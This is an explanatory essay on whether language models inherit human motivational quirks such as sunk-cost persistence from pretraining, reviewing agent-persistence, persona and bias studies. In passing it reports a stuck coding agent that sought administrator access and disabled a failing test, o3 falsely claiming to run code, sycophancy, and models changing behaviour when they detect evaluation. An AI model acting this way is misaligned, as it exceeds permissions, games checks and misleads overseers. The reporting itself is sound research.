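# Which human motivational quirks language models inherit from their training data

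## What would count as a motive inherited from human text

A motivational quirk is a regular way in which people fail to pursue their goals sensibly. It involves what they want, avoid or stay committed to, not just how they judge facts. People keep paying for a failing project because of the money already in it. They defend an answer because they gave it earlier, argue towards conclusions they would like to be true, put off dull work, and take a small reward now over a larger one later. Some stop early and call the job finished. Some pursue a measure of success instead of success itself, and repeated failure can push people into choices they would otherwise reject. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people with these habits, and may have picked up the habits too. But a model can also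 act stubborn or lazy for unrelated reasons, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence that it inherited the habit from human text.

### From text predictor to agent

Developers build a language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of text in billions or trillions of examples, and a training algorithm adjusts its internal connections when it predicts badly. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, such as a recipe or an argument. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers give it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. The reward can come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

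Many models now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools, such as running commands and editing files, and receives the result of each step before taking the next. A model's context is all the input it has when it produces its next output, including its own earlier steps, so forty steps into a task, much of what an agent responds to is its own writing.

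### Wanting and misjudging

Decision analysts already distinguish between cognitive and motivational biases. *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) defines a cognitive bias as a systematic gap between the answer a formal rule gives and the answer a person gives. In anchoring, for example, a person's estimate stays too close to a number mentioned earlier, even if they have no desire for a particular answer. In a motivational bias, the desirability of an outcome or option influences the judgement, as when experts give optimistic forecasts for a plan they favour. The term "motivational quirk" also covers choices, since people can judge the odds of a failing project correctly and still refuse to abandon it.

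The line between a motive and a reasoning error is contested. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt classify sunk costs (past spending that no decision can recover) as a cognitive bias, and an easily corrected one, because an analyst can leave past spending out of the calculation. Yet they grant that decision-makers may still feel the "tug" of those costs, which sounds much more like a motive than a miscalculation. Psychologists argued for years over whether supposed cases of motivated thinking were just imperfect information processing, and stopped without settling the question.

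Test batteries for language models mostly don't make the distinction. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases, using pairs of prompts that differed only in the element meant to trigger the bias. Each bias appeared in at least some models. But on the paper's scale from −1 to 1, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.60 for anchoring and only 0.12 for escalation of commitment, the habit of putting more into a failing course. In the test for status-quo bias, the models on average clearly favoured change. A finding that models "have human biases" is therefore weak evidence about whether they have human motives.

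### Portrayal, choice and internal state

"The model has this quirk" can mean three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim, which no one seriously doubts, is that a model can portray a person with the quirk. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a story completed by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a job reference and David, who secretly wants the same job, provides a lukewarm one. Writing such a story requires some representation of what David wants, but it does not show that an assistant built on the same base model would undermine a colleague.

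A stronger claim is that the model shows the quirk in its own choices, when nobody has asked it to play a part. Questionnaires are a poor way to test this. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) gave models an agreeable persona, a character with traits and aims for the model to enact. The models then described themselves as much more agreeable, but a test found no reliable change in their sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared 25 models' self-reports with their choices in scenarios built from the same questionnaire statements, and found that the reports predicted the choices poorly.

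*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) partly defends self-reports. It points out that most of this work relies on the Big Five, a set of broad personality traits with limited power to predict specific behaviour. The paper therefore also tests narrower questions, and compares reports from the same session as the behaviour with reports from a separate one. It concludes that self-reports are useful only under some conditions. A model's opinion of how it would treat a failing project is still weak evidence of how it does treat one.

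The strongest claim is that an internal state produces the choice. Neither the model's behaviour nor its written reasoning can establish this, because both are outputs. Researchers have to find a pattern in the model's internal activity, change it and see how behaviour changes. Steering does this by adding a chosen direction to that activity. Marks and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers took internal features that were active on text about sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic people and injected them into an assistant, which then behaved in the same ways. An equivalent result for a motivational quirk would have to change what the agent chooses to do, not only its tone.

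"Motive" here means a stable disposition to make certain choices across situations and wordings. Some philosophers think desire is little more than this. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) sets out a dispositionalist view, on which a language agent has desires if it is disposed to behave like a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. Whether the agent feels anything is a separate question. It is also disputed whether the characters that models play are real, and *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends the view that they and their minds are, against "illusionism" about them. We can predict whether an agent will keep retrying without settling these questions.

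### The twentieth attempt

Suppose a coding agent has tried nineteen times to fix a bug, each time in roughly the same way, and each time the fix has failed. It tries again. In a human programmer we might call this stubbornness. For the agent there are at least four explanations, and more than one can be true at once:

- Calculation: another attempt is a sensible response to the situation or the instructions, so there is no quirk to explain.
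- Reward: post-training rewarded persistence.
- Context: the model is continuing the pattern already present in its context.
- Inheritance: the model learned from human text that people who have put this much into a fix keep going.

Agents do behave like this. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took solvable repair tasks and broke the environment around them, for instance by making the source folder read-only. They marked the step at which each agent had seen enough to know it was stuck. In one run, an agent using Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had that evidence by step 5. It kept retrying the write, tried to gain administrator access, disabled the failing test, and stopped only when its 80-step budget ran out. Across eight models, on faults that only outside help could fix, 98.6% of runs collected enough evidence, and 33.5% still used up the budget.

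Calculation is the first explanation to consider, because if it succeeds, the other three are unnecessary. Let *p* be the chance that the next attempt works given all the failures so far, *V* the value of a fix, and *c* the effort of trying, measured in the same units as *V*. Leaving aside what a failure might teach, another attempt is worthwhile whenever *pV* > *c*. If a fix is worth a hundred times the effort of one attempt, a 2% chance is enough. Past effort matters only through what the failures reveal about *p*.

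That chance usually falls quickly. *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) found that the gain from each further debugging attempt shrank exponentially. For a 2023 version of GPT-4, it was almost nothing by the third attempt, while a smaller model still gained from its fifth. The cut-off will differ for newer models and harder tasks, so the choice of twenty is arbitrary.

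Hindsight also makes agents look more stubborn than they are. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, annotated 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. The median step was 7 for the decisive error, about 12 for the point past recovery, and about 16 for the first outward sign of trouble. An agent that carries on until that sign appears may have no reason to stop. The length of failed runs doesn't prove much either. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found them 12.6% to 82.5% longer on average than successful ones, depending on the agent and benchmark, but agents take longer and fail more often on hard problems whatever their motives.

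An agent's persistence would suggest calculation if it quit sooner when success was less likely or attempts used more resources, and ignored how much effort it had already made. The blocked runs that Chen and colleagues describe are hard to explain this way, since the evidence showed that further attempts could not work. Calculation could still explain them, because an agent with an instruction to fix the bug and 80 steps it can use without penalty may treat unused steps as worthless and stopping as disobedience. When the researchers added a tool for handing the problem to a human, with instructions for its use, the share of runs that used up the step budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. If the agents were deeply attached to the failing fix, the tool should have had less effect. But people also abandon lost causes more readily when someone offers them a respectable way out, and one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B,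 rarely used the tool.

Chen and colleagues attribute over-persistence to training that rewards only completion. If only a passing patch earns reward, an agent gets nothing for giving up but full reward for finding a fix on the twentieth attempt. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from finished models. A direct test would train copies of one base model under different rewards and check whether a copy that is also rewarded for well-founded requests for help stops sooner. If persistence changed with the reward while the pretraining text stayed the same, that would be strong evidence for the reward explanation.

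The natural way to test the effect of context is to erase the failures from it. In *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025), all six models tested improved when they got a fresh start at a well-chosen moment. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from 72.56% to 82.82% accuracy. Outside interruption can also help. *Wink* (2026), which sent course corrections to misbehaving coding agents, attributes 39% of the recoveries it examined to escape from infinite loops, though in 37% of the failed rescues the agent had disregarded the correction.

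These results fit a model that is repeating the pattern in its own transcript. They do not rule out something more like human commitment, because a fresh start also removes any knowledge of the effort spent. A better test would replace the nineteen attempts with a one-sentence summary that includes how much effort they took. If the agent then tries something else, the repeated pattern probably caused it to persist before. If it still sticks with the old fix, an inherited motive becomes a more likely explanation than before, and the repeated pattern a less likely one.

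The claim that a motive is inherited needs positive evidence of its own, even when the other explanations have problems. The persona selection model, the view that post-training refines a character from among those learned in pretraining, makes inheritance plausible but does not show that it happened. Better evidence would be that a model's persistence with a failing approach depends on things that matter to people but should not matter to an agent that is only calculating, such as whether the model chose the approach itself or took it over from someone else. The case would be stronger if the base model showed the same pattern, and if the pattern remained when developers changed the post-training on that same base model.

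Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran a swap of this kind in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They trained OLMo-7B and T5-11B separately on each model's set of instruction examples, then measured 32 biases in the resulting models. The models grouped more by pretraining than by instruction data, with scores of 0.104 and 0.028 on a standard clustering measure that runs from −1 to 1. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral gave the same ordering.

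This is the right sort of experiment, but its support for inheritance is limited. A score of 0.104 means the clusters are loose. The two main models differ in architecture as well as training text, the controlled swap changed instruction examples but not reinforcement learning, and most of the biases were cognitive rather than motivational. Post-training also matters more than the main finding suggests. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that three biases were stronger in instruction-tuned models. In the swap study itself, OLMo's base model scored 0.00 on one measure of belief bias (judging an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable), while its instruction-tuned version scored 0.53. Pretraining could have created a latent bias that later training brought out, but if a base model's score of zero is compatible with inheritance, we need some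 other result that would count against it.

### When the model has read the experiment

Psychology has many ready-made tests for human quirks, and language models' training data probably includes descriptions of most of them. A test is contaminated if the training data includes it or a famous experiment like it. The model may then recognise the test and reproduce the human result without having the disposition.

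*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Among other experiments, the study ran Solomon Asch's conformity test on language models. In Asch's original, a group of actors gives an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and roughly a third of real participants go along. Bose varied whether the prompt named the experiment and whether it used the textbook lines or an invented equivalent with strings of symbols. With the textbook version presented as a routine task, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B never conformed. When the prompt named the experiment, the model conformed 83.3% of the time, sometimes stating the correct answer before overriding it. With the experiment named but the invented symbols in place of the lines, it conformed 39.2% of the time.

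Naming the experiment in the prompt had no effect on two Llama models. But when the prompt also described the model as warm and cooperative, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of textbook trials and 3.8% of invented ones. The textbook trials alone would have looked like a replication.

Using new scenarios does not fully solve the problem. Bose tested framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes are presented as gains or as losses. gpt-oss-120B showed almost no framing effect until the prompt named the experiment, and then the effect was larger on an invented scenario than on the classic one. This difference rules out word-for-word recall of the textbook result, but the model may have learned the general pattern of a framing experiment and followed it.

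Contamination can also hide a quirk. Text describing the sunk cost fallacy usually explains why it is a fallacy, so a model may give the approved answer to a familiar vignette but behave quite differently after many failures on a long task. A null result on a famous vignette is therefore weak evidence too. A test embedded in ordinary work, such as a read-only folder encountered during a software repair, is much harder to recognise, although some reasoning models can tell that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour in response.

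## How motives in human writing could reach an AI assistant

For the inheritance explanation to hold, a habit has to travel from text that people wrote into the choices of an assistant that developers trained afterwards. The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026, describes a route:

1. To predict human writing well, a model has to represent what the people in it want.
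2. Doing this across a huge body of text teaches the model many different characters.
3. Post-training selects one character, the Assistant, and refines it.
4. The Assistant keeps human traits that nobody trained it to have.

According to *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), Andreas argued in 2022 that language models learn to model the agents behind human text, and Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a chatbot is best understood as role-playing an agent that its prompt specifies. Even if both are right, an assistant may not pick up the motives in human writing. Post-training could remove a human habit, or create a similar one that was not inherited.

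### From prediction to character

A forum user who has spent three posts defending an expensive camera will probably defend it in the fourth, and a model that represents the user's attachment to the camera will predict that post better than one that tracks only the topic. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, because persona and situation together predict the behaviour.

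Marks and colleagues describe a strict version of the selection step, in which training works like updating on evidence. Let *h* be a hypothesis about who is writing, *x* the text so far and *y* the continuation. The base model's prediction is an average over possible writers:

P(*y* | *x*) = Σ P(*h* | *x*) · P(*y* | *x*, *h*), summed over *h*

Training on the answer *y* then raises the weight of the writers who were likely to give it:

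P(*h* | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*h* | *x*) · P(*y* | *x*, *h*)

Suppose the model starts with equal weight on a patient assistant, who would give a thorough answer 80% of the time, and a hurried one, who would do so 20% of the time. Training on a single thorough answer raises the weight on the patient assistant from 50% to 80%. Suppose also that patient people, as they appear in text, are reluctant to drop work they have begun. That reluctance gains weight too, so the model could pick up a quirk that the training example had nothing to do with and that nobody rewarded.

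Marks and colleagues think the strict version is somewhat too strong, since post-training also teaches some new things. They still expect post-training to rely mainly on existing characters. Nearly all the training examples are conversations that a helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly have, so adapting a character is an easier way to fit them than learning to pursue goals from scratch. They cite mixed evidence on how much post-training adds. Models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to gain abilities their base versions lacked.

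*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes the resulting Assistant as a product of fragments from many speakers, with values that come from whatever those fragments contain. If so, the Assistant need not resemble any one person. It could have one human quirk and lack another that usually goes with it, so researchers would need to test each quirk separately.

### Human traits in the finished assistant

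Assistants sometimes describe themselves as if they were human. A Claude model running a vending-machine business promised to make a delivery to a customer in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. Developers have no obvious reason to reward either claim, and Marks and colleagues make the same point about assistants' expressions of distress.

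Some characters in text are not human, however. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from writing about AI takeover. A habit an assistant picked up from text may therefore come from fiction about machines.

These examples are mostly self-descriptions, which are a poor guide to choices. The account is also hard to refute with behaviour alone. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed in its reasoning, denied it in its answer and then agreed again. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a coherent character and failing. They accept that behaviour very unlike any character's would be evidence against their account, but if odd behaviour can always be explained as a failed portrayal, little behaviour could count as such evidence.

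Some evidence points the other way. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), models chose their own learning goals differently from people, and in a separate task most models also differed on measures such as how long they persisted with a goal. Instructing the models to act as human participants had little effect. Human text is full of people choosing goals and sticking to them, so an assistant doesn't necessarily acquire a habit just because it appears in the text.

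The internal evidence for reuse is stronger. Researchers can break a model's activity into features, which are patterns that respond to particular concepts, and features found in a base model usually still fit its post-trained version. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found emotion as readable in base models as in instruction-tuned ones. However, Marks and colleagues point out that features that carry over may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may be missing the new ones.

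*The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction in the activity of two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, that is associated with being the Assistant. When the researchers added this direction to the corresponding base models and had them complete sentences about their own purpose and traits, the completions shifted towards helpful human types. Post-training apparently started from characters like these and later added the idea that the Assistant is an AI.

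Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied something closer to wanting than the findings above. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, worked out from the choices how strongly it favoured each task, and found a direction in the model's internal activity that predicted the strength of that preference. Using this direction to steer the model towards one task and away from the other could move its chance of choosing a task from about 1% to about 99%.

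The same direction also predicted the preferences of other personas. An evil persona's preferences were weakly negatively correlated with the Assistant's (−0.15), but the direction found with the Assistant still predicted them, with a correlation of 0.24. The models therefore seem to represent different characters' preferences partly in the same way, as we would expect if the Assistant is one character among many. But the study used post-trained models, so it does not show that this shared representation came from pretraining. It also tested ordinary preferences between tasks, not quirks.

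### How much the character explains

If all of an assistant's motives belong to the Assistant character, knowing the character is enough to predict them. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether this is so. At one extreme, the model is a shoggoth, an alien creature behind a smiling mask, which has its own goals, possibly inscrutable ones, and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them. At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant neutrally, and only the character pursues goals.

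One intermediate possibility is that post-training adds a simple mechanism for switching characters, which Marks and colleagues call a router. Their example is a model trained to keep users engaged, which learns to change persona until it finds one that the user responds to. The system as a whole then pursues engagement, even though none of the personas has that goal. A coding agent could become persistent in the same way, and human psychology would then be of little help in predicting when it stops. Another intermediate possibility is that a second human-like character is playing the Assistant, as an actor would.

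A coin-flip experiment tests the operating-system view. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user says a coin will decide between two tasks. Heads means a probability question about dice, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result. The user is speaking, not the Assistant, so a neutral predictor should treat the coin as fair. The model continued with heads 88% of the time and with tails 1%. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically stayed around 50%.

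*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) found a similar tilt in most of the post-trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models tested, and almost none in their base versions. Nguyen also tested OLMo, a model family whose developers publish a copy from each training stage. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 Instruct, the tilt appeared during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The related Think model, whose pairs compared the quality of reasoning rather than the assistant's conduct, never developed it.

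In OLMo, this preference came from post-training, and it affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. Perhaps the Assistant's traits spread to how the model represents other speakers, or perhaps post-training gave the underlying predictor preferences of its own. Nguyen's results are consistent with both explanations. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that post-trained models recognise when they are continuing their own output, and that their predictions become less varied when they do. It interprets this as a shift from simulating a character towards embodying one.

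A strong shoggoth view, in which a creature with its own steady goals lies behind the assistant persona, also has problems. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a programming notebook file, much as a base model might. Such a creature should have shown more interest. Gilg and colleagues also looked for a shared influence on the preferences of all the personas they tested and found no clear sign of one.

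Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is. They are also unsure whether it will last, because pretraining teaches the characters and post-training keeps growing. Reinforcement learning can produce skilled goal pursuit without human examples, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go from scratch. They did not notice the account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they describe this as an intuition rather than a measurement.

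### Swapping the instruction data

The persona selection model is a broad account, and the evidence for it is scattered. In their swap experiment, Itzhak and colleagues tested something narrower: whether differences between two assistants' biases come from their pretraining or from their instruction data.

OLMo-7B and T5-11B suited the question because their standard assistant versions were biased in opposite directions on some tests. OLMo's developers had trained its assistant version on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and an assistant. T5's was trained on Flan, which turns over a thousand language tasks into single questions and answers. Itzhak and colleagues trained each of the four pairings of model and dataset three times, for a total of 12 models, using different random seeds to vary details such as the order of the examples. To save money, they adjusted only a small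 set of added weights and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

Each bias score compares a model's answers to a neutral control prompt and to a treatment prompt that contains the trigger. In one anchoring test, the control asks a quality manager what share of the testing equipment to allocate to a new protocol. The treatment first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. If *c* is the control answer and *t* the treatment answer, the score is

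(*t* − *c*) / max(*t*, *c*)

Suppose a model answers 50% in the control and 70% in the treatment. Its score is 20/70, or 0.29. If the answers were swapped, the score would be −0.29. Scores run from −1 to 1, and the researchers treat an average between −0.088 and 0.088 as indistinguishable from zero.

A model's 32 averages form its bias vector, a point in 32-dimensional space. If pretraining matters most, models with the same base should have vectors that are close together. The silhouette score measures how well a grouping matches this pattern of closeness. A model's score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is its average distance from the rest of its own group and *b* is its average distance from the other group. A grouping's score is the average over all models. Itzhak and colleagues also built longer vectors with a separate score for each of 200 business scenarios per bias, and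 used these to check six Llama 2 and Mistral models that others had trained.

| Models grouped by | OLMo and T5, one score per bias | OLMo and T5, one score per scenario | Llama 2 and Mistral, one score per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Random labels | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Grouping the models by pretraining works better than grouping them by instruction data in every column. An algorithm that sorted the OLMo and T5 models without knowing their origins reproduced the split by base model with two exceptions. But the effect is modest. On the map with one score per bias, models were about 11% closer to those with the same base than to the others, and about 4% closer to those with the same instruction data. In the more detailed scenario scores, the grouping by instruction data was also statistically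 significant.

### What the swap cannot settle

The two quirks most relevant to this section, escalation of commitment and the preference for sooner rewards, barely appeared. Average scores across the four combinations ranged from 0.00 to 0.06 for escalation of commitment and from −0.06 to 0.08 for the preference for sooner rewards. The researchers treat scores this small as zero, so they had no quirk to trace to an origin.

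Loss aversion, the habit of weighing losses more heavily than equal gains, appeared in some models, depending on their instruction data. After training on Tulu-2, OLMo averaged 0.19 and T5 averaged 0.17. After training on Flan, they averaged −0.09 and −0.02. These scores suggest that the bias came from post-training, but the original OLMo assistant, which also learned from Tulu-2, scored −0.02, so the pattern may not be stable. Some biases also varied widely between seeds. Three T5 models that differed only in their seed scored 0.34, −0.37 and −0.51 on the endowment effect, which is overvaluing something because one owns it.

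The models are also small and old by current standards. A larger problem is that comparing pretrained models doesn't isolate the effect of the human text they were trained on. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and in how they split text into pieces, and both differences could affect their biases.

Even if the two base models differed only in their training text, the experiment would miss the most straightforward kind of inheritance, because cross-tuning explains why models differ from one another, not what they have in common with people. Both base models learned mostly from human writing. If that writing gave both of them the same human quirk to the same degree, the quirk would not separate them on the map.

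A better test would change the pretraining text and keep everything else fixed. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on different bodies of text but rejected the idea as too expensive. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) ran this type of experiment with text about AI. Some models were pretrained on extra text about well-behaved AI systems, others on extra text about badly behaved ones, and all then received identical post-training. With a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the models gave misaligned answers 9% of the time after the extra text about good behaviour and 34% of the time after ordinary, unfiltered text.

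Pretraining text can therefore change an assistant's behaviour in ways that survive post-training. The model with extra text about badly behaved AI also ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one, so an assistant does not necessarily copy whatever it read most about. Researchers could use the same method to study a motivational quirk, for example by removing accounts of people persisting with lost causes from the pretraining text and seeing whether the resulting agent gives up sooner.

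### Which habits survive later training

In earlier studies, instruction tuning strengthened some biases, but *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) recounts that some intuitive errors in early GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. Studies from 2026 suggest that the effect of post-training depends on the habit.

In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked Olmo-3-7B to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly, at each stage of its training. When one answer dominated, they asked again in 30 everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They called a preference deep if it survived the new scenarios and shallow if it did not. From the base model to the end of reinforcement learning, deep preferences rose from 9.8% to 12.6% of the questions, while shallow ones rose from 8.0% to 38.9%.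 After the instruction stage, the deepest preferences matched the base model's favourite answer 62.3% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the shallowest.

This fits the view that pretraining supplies a model's more stable habits. Vo and colleagues add that deep preferences are harder to remove than shallow ones, but their figures only partly support this. Further training on varied answers removed about two-fifths of each. Only the weaker method, rewriting the prompt, removed a clearly smaller share of the deep preferences than of the shallow ones. A preference such as a favourite butterfly is also very different from a motive.

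Giving in to other people's suggestions is closer to a motive, and the evidence favours post-training as its source. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's stated belief in a wrong answer. They counted how often a model that was right without the cue switched to the wrong answer with it. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B switched 11 times and the assistant version about 5,950 times. For OLMo-2-7B the counts were 280 and about 7,150. A base model that knows fewer answers has fewer chances to switch, but that can hardly explain gaps this large. The cues also left only faint traces inside the base models.

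Qwen-2.5-7B was the exception, with its base version switching more often than its assistant version (5,580 times against about 3,680). Qwen's developers had used earlier assistant models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. That might explain the difference, though Gupta and colleagues could not test this. Because pretraining data can now include text written by other assistants, a quirk in a recent base model is no longer proof of a human source.

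*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared models with people more generally. Base models matched human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, and the gap grew across successive generations of Qwen. Selecting one character from many could cause this, since one character matches a varied population less well than the full range does. But the finding also weakens the assumption that an assistant has a given human quirk just because its base model can predict it.

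Reinforcement learning is the least explored part of the problem. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) measured risky choices at successive stages of Olmo 3's post-training and found no systematic change from either preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), a social-bias score for the much smaller OLMo 2 1B was 0.591 after training on instruction examples, 0.599 after preference optimisation and 0.594 after 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning. Both results suggest that reinforcement learning leaves some dispositions almost unchanged. But neither study tested persistence, and rewarding an agent for finishing long tasks should affect how long it keeps trying much more directly than it affects its stereotypes.

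## Sunk costs and escalating commitment to a failing course

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that no later decision can recover. People show the sunk-cost effect when such a cost makes them more likely to continue. Suppose a company has spent $9 million on a product and needs another $1 million to finish it, but now expects only $600,000 in sales. It should stop, because finishing would increase its loss from $9 million to $9.4 million. If it expected $1.5 million in sales, it should finish, even though the project would still lose $8.5 million. The $9 million is gone in either case, so it should not affect the decision.

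Escalation of commitment is a broader term for putting more into a course of action after learning that it is going badly. Possible reasons include sunk costs, the wish to prove that the original decision was right, and the fear of losing face. A language model could share one of these motives with people and lack the others, so it matters which one an experiment tests.

### Why people keep paying

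Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine they had paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin, and had then noticed that both were on the same weekend. In the scenario, they could not sell or return either ticket, and they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more. Even so, 33 of the 61 students chose Michigan.

The effect also appeared with real money. Arkes and Blumer gave discounts at random to some of the first 60 people who bought season tickets at a university theatre. Over the first five plays, people who had paid the full $15 used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those who got $2 off and 3.29 for those who got $7 off. Over the last five plays, the groups no longer differed significantly.

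Arkes and Blumer's best-known scenario is about an airline company developing a plane that radar cannot detect. A competitor has just started selling a better one. When the company had spent $10 million and the project was 90% complete, 41 of 48 students said they would spend the remaining 10% of the budget. When an employee proposed starting such a project with the company's last $1 million, only 10 of 60 said yes. The two versions differ in more than sunk cost, because $1 million finishes a plane in the first and has to pay for a whole plane in the second. Arkes and Blumer reran the second version with a $10 million budget, in case students thought a $1 million plane would be shoddy, and again 10 of 60 said yes. They did not test a nearly finished plane that someone else had paid for, which would have been a cleaner control.

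Students who had already invested also rated the plane's chance of financial success higher, at 41% against 34%. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether this optimism caused the decision to continue or resulted from it. The sunk-cost effect may therefore come partly from misjudging the odds and partly from a motive to continue.

There are at least three explanations of the effect. One comes from prospect theory, an account of how people value gains and losses, in which each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Suppose losing *x* dollars hurts by √*x*, and someone has a ticket to a football game in a snowstorm. Sitting in the storm is as bad as losing $12, and the pleasure of the game exactly offsets it, so the pleasure is worth √12, or about 3.5. If the ticket was free, going and staying at home both come to zero. If it cost $12, staying at home comes to about −3.5. Going comes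 to 3.5 − √24, or about −1.4, because the ticket and the storm together count as a $24 loss, so the person prefers to go only because the ticket cost money.

Arkes and Blumer thought prospect theory described the sunk cost effect well but did not explain the psychology behind it. They suggested that people persist because they do not want to seem wasteful, and stopping means admitting the earlier money was wasted.

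The third explanation is self-justification. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, business students chose which part of a company to fund, learned how it had done, and then decided how much more to give it. Students whose own choice had turned out badly gave that part more money than students whose choice had turned out well. According to *Vicarious entrapment*, people want to see themselves positively and failure threatens that view, so they invest more in the hope of proving themselves right. The paper cites several studies in which people escalated less when they were not personally responsible for the first decision.

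The evidence that personal responsibility strengthens the sunk-cost effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found only partial support for Staw's result, and Arkes and Blumer found only moderate support for a role for personal involvement. A model that treats its own past decisions the same as other people's may therefore still have a human-like aversion to waste.

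### Staw's experiment with o4-mini

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini through 6,500 trials of investment decisions based on Staw's experiment. In the version closest to the original, o4-mini played a financial executive who had put $10 million of research money into one of two divisions. Five years later, it saw the results and split another $20 million between the two. In half of this version's 2,000 trials, a predecessor had made the first decision instead.

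When the chosen division had done badly, o4-mini gave it an average of $4.65 million if the model had made the choice itself and $5.18 million if the predecessor had. This difference is small but statistically clear, and the reverse of the human pattern. When the division had done well, the averages were $14.41 million and $14.19 million, which do not reliably differ. The model mostly put money where the results were better, as the calculation explanation predicts.

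But this experiment tests the effect of responsibility, not of sunk costs. In every trial, someone had already invested $10 million, so it cannot show how o4-mini would have split the money without that earlier investment. Only the responsible executive was told that senior management was watching closely and that keeping the job depended on sound judgement, which could have made the model more careful. The scenario also closely follows a famous experiment, including decisions dated 1967 and 1972, so o4-mini may have recognised it.

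In another 2,000 trials, o4-mini advised a vice-president who had made the first investment alone and now proposed either to reinvest in the same division or to switch to the other. The results are hard to reconcile with the first experiment:

| How the first division had done | Vice-president's plan | Trials in which o4-mini supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Well | Reinvest | 5.6% |
| Well | Switch | 85.8% |
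| Badly | Reinvest | 0.0% |
| Badly | Switch | 12.6% |

As an investor, o4-mini gave most of the money to a division that was doing well. As an adviser, it apparently opposed reinvesting in such a division and supported abandoning it. It also rejected most proposals to leave a failing division, although as an investor it had moved money away from such divisions. The two "switch" rows would make sense if the researchers had counted support for the original division instead of support for the plan, but the 5.6% support for reinvesting in a successful division would still be very strange. Barkett and colleagues treat these trials as further evidence that the model avoids escalation. Until someone checks how they scored the answers, the trials are good evidence only that o4-mini never supported putting more money into a failing division.

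Barkett and colleagues also had pairs of agents discuss a failing investment for three rounds before deciding. Pairs with a decision-maker and an assistant escalated in 115 of 249 trials (46.2%), while pairs of peers escalated in 249 of 251 (99.2%).

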